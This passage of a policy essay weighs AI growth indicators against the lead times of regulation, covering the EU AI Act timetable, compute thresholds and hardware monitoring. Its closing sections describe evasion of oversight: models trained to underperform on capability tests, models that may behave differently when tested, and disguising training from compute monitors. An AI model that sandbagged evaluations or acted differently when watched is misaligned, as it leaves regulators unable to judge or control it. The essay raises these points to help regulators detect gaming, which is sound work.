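Chatham House, a British think tank, criticises such rankings more broadly, arguing that "readiness" and "capacity" for AI are ambiguous concepts and that indexes measure them with inconsistent stand-ins. In an index by the consultancy Oxford Insights, having a national AI strategy counted as much as the national rate of internet use, and seven of the ten indicators came from other indexes. Several rankings rely on LinkedIn profiles, but people can exaggerate their skills on them, and the profiles are more common in some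 countries than others. Citation data can under-represent researchers from poorer countries. Chatham House also objects to treating AI as a race, because governments that aim for a higher rank may neglect things the index leaves out, such as the rule of law and a free press.

Some of this criticism is out of date. Fattorini and colleagues report that the Oxford Insights index had 39 indicators by 2024. They argue that a composite gives a fuller picture than investment or publications alone and makes a large dataset easier to use. Their tool uses only public data and lets users change the weights, which partly answers the objection because a government can check whether its rank changes under different priorities. It can also look at the separate pillars, which are more useful than the overall rank for deciding what to improve. But changing the weights cannot correct a biased indicator or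 add one that nobody has measured.

Country rankings are a poor measure of pace. If every country doubled its papers, patents and investment in a year, min-max scores recalculated for that year would not change. An index of pace would have to combine growth rates, and the choice of weights would largely determine the result. Giving 90% of the weight to the growth of publications and 10% to that of computing power produces a doubling time of 4.7 years. Reversing the weights reduces it to ten months.

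## Using the trends to decide when to regulate

An official deciding when to regulate AI can usefully compare the growth rate of whatever the rule would cover with the time it takes to make the rule and put it into effect. This comparison does not require a single growth rate for the whole field.

### Collingridge's dilemma and the lag of law

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why good timing is difficult. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them while they can still change the technology, and Collingridge argued that this rarely happens. Early on, a technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify controlling it. By the time the effects are apparent, he concluded, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge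 and the dilemma of control*). He explained that the technology has often become "part of the whole economics and social fabric" by then (quoted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018).

Growth indicators help with only half of this dilemma. They can show how fast a technology is changing and spreading, but not how harmful it is. Computing capacity, for example, could grow at the same rate whether the models trained on it were harmless or dangerous.

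Genus and Stirling complain that researchers cite the dilemma far more often than they use Collingridge's remedies for it. Collingridge wanted governments to prefer decisions they could later correct and to keep several technical options open. Many small units leave more options open than a few very large ones that need specialised, expensive infrastructure. By that standard, AI is becoming harder to control, because companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on large data centres.

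A related claim is that law lags behind technology, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collected evidence that technology was speeding up, including growth in computing power and nanotechnology patents, while legislatures, agencies and courts were taking longer to react. One example is a US air pollution law in which Congress tied requirements to a particular ozone standard, although the same law required the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically.

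Fast growth in patents or computing power does not by itself show that the law is out of date. A general duty to sell safe products can cover a machine invented after the duty became law. A gap is more likely when a law contains a number or description that stops fitting the technology, as happened with the ozone law.

The length of the lag also depends on politics. Industrial accidents were common in the United States by about 1870, but no state had a general workers' compensation law in force before 1910. Germany, which had similar machines, passed one in the 1880s.

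The European Union's AI Act had the opposite problem. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations. The Commission had acted while control was easy, but it could not know which kind of AI would matter most.

### Comparing a rule's lead time with growth

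An official can estimate when to start work on a rule in four steps:

1. Estimate the lead time, from the decision to regulate until companies have to comply. This includes drafting, votes, technical standards, setting up a regulator and any transition period. Past rules are a better guide than planned dates.
2. Choose the indicator closest to what the rule covers, and find its doubling time. For a rule on training large models, this could be training compute. For a rule on AI in hiring, it could be the share of employers that use such systems.
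3. Estimate how many times the indicator can grow before the rule has to be in force. If that number is M, the time available is the doubling time × log₂ M.
4. Compare the time available with the lead time. If it is shorter or about the same, start now. If it is much longer, wait and use the time to learn about the effects. If nobody can estimate M with any confidence, pass a rule now whose duties begin only when a measurement reaches a set level, called a trigger.

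Suppose a rule needs three years to take effect. By then, computing capacity will be about 36 times as large if it grows 3.3-fold a year (3.3³), or about 16 times as large if it grows 2.5-fold a year. At the faster rate, capacity would reach the 16-fold level only about eight months sooner. An error in the growth rate therefore matters less for timing a rule than for forecasting capacity.

Now suppose the rule must be in force before capacity has grown tenfold, which takes 1.9 years at the faster rate and 2.5 years at the slower one. A rule that takes three years to prepare would be late at either rate, so the official should start at once. Work on a rule that takes one year could wait 11 to 18 months.

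A trigger shortens the lead time but doesn't remove it, because companies still need time to comply and the data arrive late. Suppose the indicator doubles every nine months, as the computing power of chips sold has done since 2024. If companies need six months to comply and the data are three months old, the indicator will double between measurement and compliance. The trigger therefore has to be half the level that worries the official. With immediate data, it could be 63% of that level.

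Waiting to regulate is riskier when a regulator can't undo what happens in the meantime. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a rule against releasing dangerous open-weight models has to be in force before they are released.

### The AI Act's real timetable

Measured from the Commission's proposal in April 2021, the AI Act's lead times range from under four years to over seven.

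| Rules | Original start | Current start | Time from proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight banned practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged | 3.8 years |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | 4.3 years |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 6.6 years |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 7.3 years |

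The two later dates come from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which attributes the delay to late technical standards and to countries that were slow to set up their authorities. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, about three years and three months after the proposal, and the rules for high-risk uses will start three years and four months later. An official who counted only the time needed to pass the law would have underestimated the lead time by about half.

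Even delaying the high-risk rules took eight months. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed the delay on 19 November 2025. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the final text appeared on 24 July 2026 and came into force three days later, six days before the rules would have begun to apply. Until then, companies had to prepare for a deadline that might be postponed. At 2.5-fold annual growth, the computing power of chips sold would have increased by a factor of 1.9 during those eight months.

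For high-risk uses, however, chip sales are the wrong indicator. They would grow 3.4-fold during the 16-month delay, while use in Europe would rise by only about 70% if it grew as fast as the share of US firms using AI did in the year to October 2026.

Some effects of the delay will last beyond 2027. A high-risk system that is already on the market when the rules start is mostly exempt until its design changes significantly. Units of the same model sold later are exempt too. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The delay therefore gives companies 16 more months to launch systems that may never have to meet the rules.

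In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gave itself more time. She mainly objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. If she is right, a later start date only postpones the problem, and comparing lead times with growth rates cannot show whether a rule's content is sensible.

The same amending law shows that legislators can move faster against a harm they can already see. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists as the ninth banned practice, took effect on 2 December 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed the amendments. The harm was widespread by then, as Collingridge would have predicted, but legislators could still target a specific use without changing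 the underlying technology.

### Compute thresholds and who can change them

The AI Act presumes that general-purpose models above a compute threshold pose a "systemic risk", and it requires their developers to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Several American rules have used a threshold ten times higher.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
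| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Duties began in August 2025 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10²⁶ | Withdrawn in May 2025 |

The executive order, which lasted 15 months, required developers to report large training runs. It also covered clusters of computers capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. At 30% of its peak speed, such a cluster would take 39 days to carry out 10²⁶ operations. A threshold for clusters gives earlier warning than one for models, because a developer needs the machines before it can train the model.

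The AI Diffusion Framework would have controlled exports of advanced chips and of the weights of some models. The Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the framework two days before companies had to start complying. A change of government ended both federal rules before growth in computing could make their thresholds obsolete. An estimate of how long a rule will remain useful should therefore allow for politics as well as growth.

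The largest models now far exceed the European threshold for training compute. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4 used about twice the threshold that negotiators agreed on in December 2023. When the duties began in August 2025, the largest known model, Grok 4, had used about 50 times the threshold. By October 2026, GPT-6 Astra had used nearly 100 times the threshold.

Whether the EU should raise the threshold depends on its purpose. If the aim is to cover only the few most advanced models, the threshold has to rise with the largest training run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that a fixed threshold will capture more new models each year, which would keep increasing the regulator's workload. If the aim is to cover every model with dangerous abilities, there is a case for lowering the threshold. Training methods had been getting about 2.5 times as efficient each year, according to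 *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024). If that continued, 10²⁵ operations in December 2026 could achieve as much as about 1.6 × 10²⁶ three years earlier.

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Parliament and the Council of member states then have three months to block the change, and either can extend that period by another three. The Commission has this power for five years from August 2024, and it renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the Act has no formula for adjusting the number. If the Commission needed six months to prepare a change, the whole process would take nine to twelve months. Chip sales would at least double in that time if they kept growing at their recent pace. The Commission should therefore choose a threshold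 that suits the date when it will take effect.

California's legislature has to pass a new law to change its threshold, although its technology department must give advice every year. Marchant and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of this kind as one remedy for the pacing problem. Legislators introduced the current law in January 2025, after the governor had vetoed an earlier bill, and it took effect a year later. If the department recommends a change in January 2027, the new threshold would probably take effect in January 2028 at the earliest. By then the largest training run could be about 18 times the current threshold if it keeps doubling every 18 months, or 67 times if it grows 4.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI once expected. The department should give legislators that range instead of a single forecast.

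### Four positions on timing

Researchers who disagree about when to regulate AI often accept the same growth figures but base their arguments on different ones. Bengio and colleagues want governments to act early because progress may be sudden. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to spread slowly enough for society to adapt. Pilz, Heim and Brown see the time before a new capability spreads as a chance to prepare for it. Whittlestone and Clark think governments should first build the capacity to monitor AI.

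| Position | Indicator it depends on | Reading that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Act early | Growth in capabilities and in the resources behind them | Several years of steady or slowing progress, with dangerous abilities arriving when forecasters expected them |
| Rely on slow diffusion | Hours of use, and use without human checks in high-stakes work | Either one growing several-fold before a rule could take effect |
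| Use the interval | The lag between the first model with a capability and widely available ones | A lag shorter than the time needed to prepare |
| Monitor first | The delay before officials learn of a development | Officials learning sooner but deciding no better or faster |

Bengio and colleagues argue that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too soon. When they wrote, spending on training the leading models was tripling each year, each dollar bought 1.4 times as much computing as the year before, and training efficiency was improving 2.5-fold a year. Together, these gains amount to a roughly tenfold increase in effective training compute a year (3 × 1.4 × 2.5 = 10.5), or more than a thousandfold in three years.

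Those figures describe fast, steady growth, which an official could plan for. The hacking ability of the best closed models jumped later, in April 2026, which is better evidence that progress can be sudden. One jump does not show that the next dangerous ability will arrive in the same way, but an official whose rule takes four years has to start work before knowing whether it will.

Bengio and colleagues propose rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows, so that regulation doesn't depend on one forecast. Until those rules are ready, companies would commit to specific safety measures if tests found specific dangerous abilities. The plan is weak because it relies on tests, which the same paper warns can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one. A trigger based on such tests needs a wide safety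 margin, and a government would still need the power to act when a test had missed a dangerous ability.

**Relying on slow diffusion.** Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI affects society mainly through its use, which can grow only as fast as people and organisations change how they work. In their view, this leaves time to notice and correct problems. They favour resilience, meaning measures that help society withstand harm whatever its source, and warn that drastic restrictions based on uncertain forecasts could make things worse by concentrating power in a few companies.

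Surveys of executives partly support Narayanan and Kapoor, since most respondents had seen no effect of AI on jobs or productivity at their firms. However, a single criminal group could do serious damage with a model that hardly anyone else used. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on other defences, such as using AI to find and fix the software flaws that attackers exploit. Their position is therefore stronger for AI in offices and schools than for rare, severe misuse, where the outcome depends on whether defenders act quickly enough.

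Pilz, Heim and Brown reason that if the leading developers report a new capability when they discover it, governments and companies can prepare defences before others catch up. If open models took seven months, the upper end of most recent estimates, to match the April 2026 jump in hacking ability, the time to prepare ended in November.

No major law can pass in that time, so emergency powers have to be created beforehand. The interval is long enough to use those powers, repair software, or warn hospitals and banks. Reporting delays make the usable interval shorter than the measured lag. If a company takes two months to report a new ability and open models follow after six, only four months are left. Defenders gain time if the company discovers the ability in an unreleased model and reports it immediately.

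**Monitoring first**

Whittlestone and Clark want governments to measure the abilities and effects of AI systems continuously, so that officials can spot threats early and judge whether policies are working. Their argument does not depend on how fast AI progresses, so it is the easiest of the four to accept. Bengio and colleagues also call for registers of leading models, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and monitoring of supercomputers.

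Governments now depend heavily on what companies tell them. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have no independent technical means of checking reported training compute. The quickest improvement would be to use records that cloud companies already keep for billing, such as the type and number of chips and how long a customer uses them. Software can also recognise AI training from patterns in power and network use. Ansari cites a test in which this software was 95% accurate across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. Customers can split a job between several cloud companies, and cloud records do not cover a developer's own data centres.

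Monitoring can become an excuse for delay if officials keep asking for better data. They can avoid this by deciding in advance what level of an indicator would make them act. An indicator that doubles every nine months grows 26% in three months, so officials who get their data three months sooner can set that trigger 26% higher and impose fewer unnecessary rules.

An official could reasonably follow Bengio and colleagues on the few most capable models and Narayanan and Kapoor on most everyday uses. The two groups disagree mainly about whether a new model could cause severe harm before many people use it, and whether defences could be ready in time. Tests of dangerous abilities and records of how long defenders take to respond are more relevant to these questions than adoption surveys or chip sales, which can't settle them.

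### Is the window for hardware rules closing?

Some proposals would build the monitoring into the chips. A chip could count its operations and report them, or stop when it reached a limit. Ansari argues that time for such rules is running out, because they are practical only while just a few companies make advanced chips. Ansari cites estimates that developing reliable meters would take 18 months to four years, and deploying them widely another four. If work had started when the paper appeared in April 2026, the meters would become widespread between late 2031 and early 2034.

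There is good evidence for the lead time but not for the closing date. The relevant indicator is the share of the world's AI computing power that comes from companies that cooperating governments can regulate. That share does not seem to be falling quickly, since Epoch AI expects memory shortages to limit Huawei's output for several years. A large rise in sales by chip makers outside those governments' reach would support Ansari's claim, while several more years without one would count against it. The window could also close if training becomes efficient enough, or if developers learn to spread it over many small sites, because they might then be able to train a dangerous model without anyone noticing the chips they use.

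Rapid growth would make the meters easier to introduce than a four-year wait suggests. If total capacity grew 2.5-fold a year and every new chip had a meter, chips without one would make up 40% of the total after one year, 16% after two and under 3% after four. But today's chips would still exist, and they are enough to train models as large as today's.

Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and a determined user could tamper with them. They might be good enough for domestic rules with cooperative companies, but a treaty between rivals would need much stronger protection. Ansari's ratings suggest funding research on that protection first. Doing so now would keep the option open without committing any government to use it, which fits Collingridge's advice.

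### When companies aim at the number

Once a law depends on an indicator, companies have a reason to change the indicator without changing what it stands for. Economists call this Goodhart's law. It affected patent counts when Chinese local governments paid for applications, and it has already affected rules on chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of links between chips. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800, which had slower links but kept most of their computing speed. The government took a year to restrict those chips too.

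A developer could get around a compute threshold by stopping training just short of it, or by training a small model on the answers of a larger one and reporting only the small model's compute. It could also start from someone else's model. For example, adding 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ would stay below the one-third limit in the European guidelines. Capability tests can also be evaded, because a developer can train a model to do badly on them. Bengio and colleagues also warn that advanced models might behave differently when tested.

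Regulators can look for gaming of a compute threshold by comparing how many models fall just below it with how many fall just above it. Without gaming, the two numbers should be similar. A cluster at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a gap above 10²⁶ would suggest that developers were avoiding California's rules. Outsiders could not see such a pattern, because even Epoch AI's most confident estimates can be wrong by a factor of three. A regulator would need the developers' own figures and a way to check them.

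The AI Act makes avoidance harder by letting the Commission classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. This gives companies less certainty but removes much of the incentive to stop at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations. A government can also monitor some indicators without attaching legal duties to them. If reported training compute levelled off just below a threshold while chip purchases and test scores kept rising, officials would have good reason to inspect the reports before concluding that progress had slowed.
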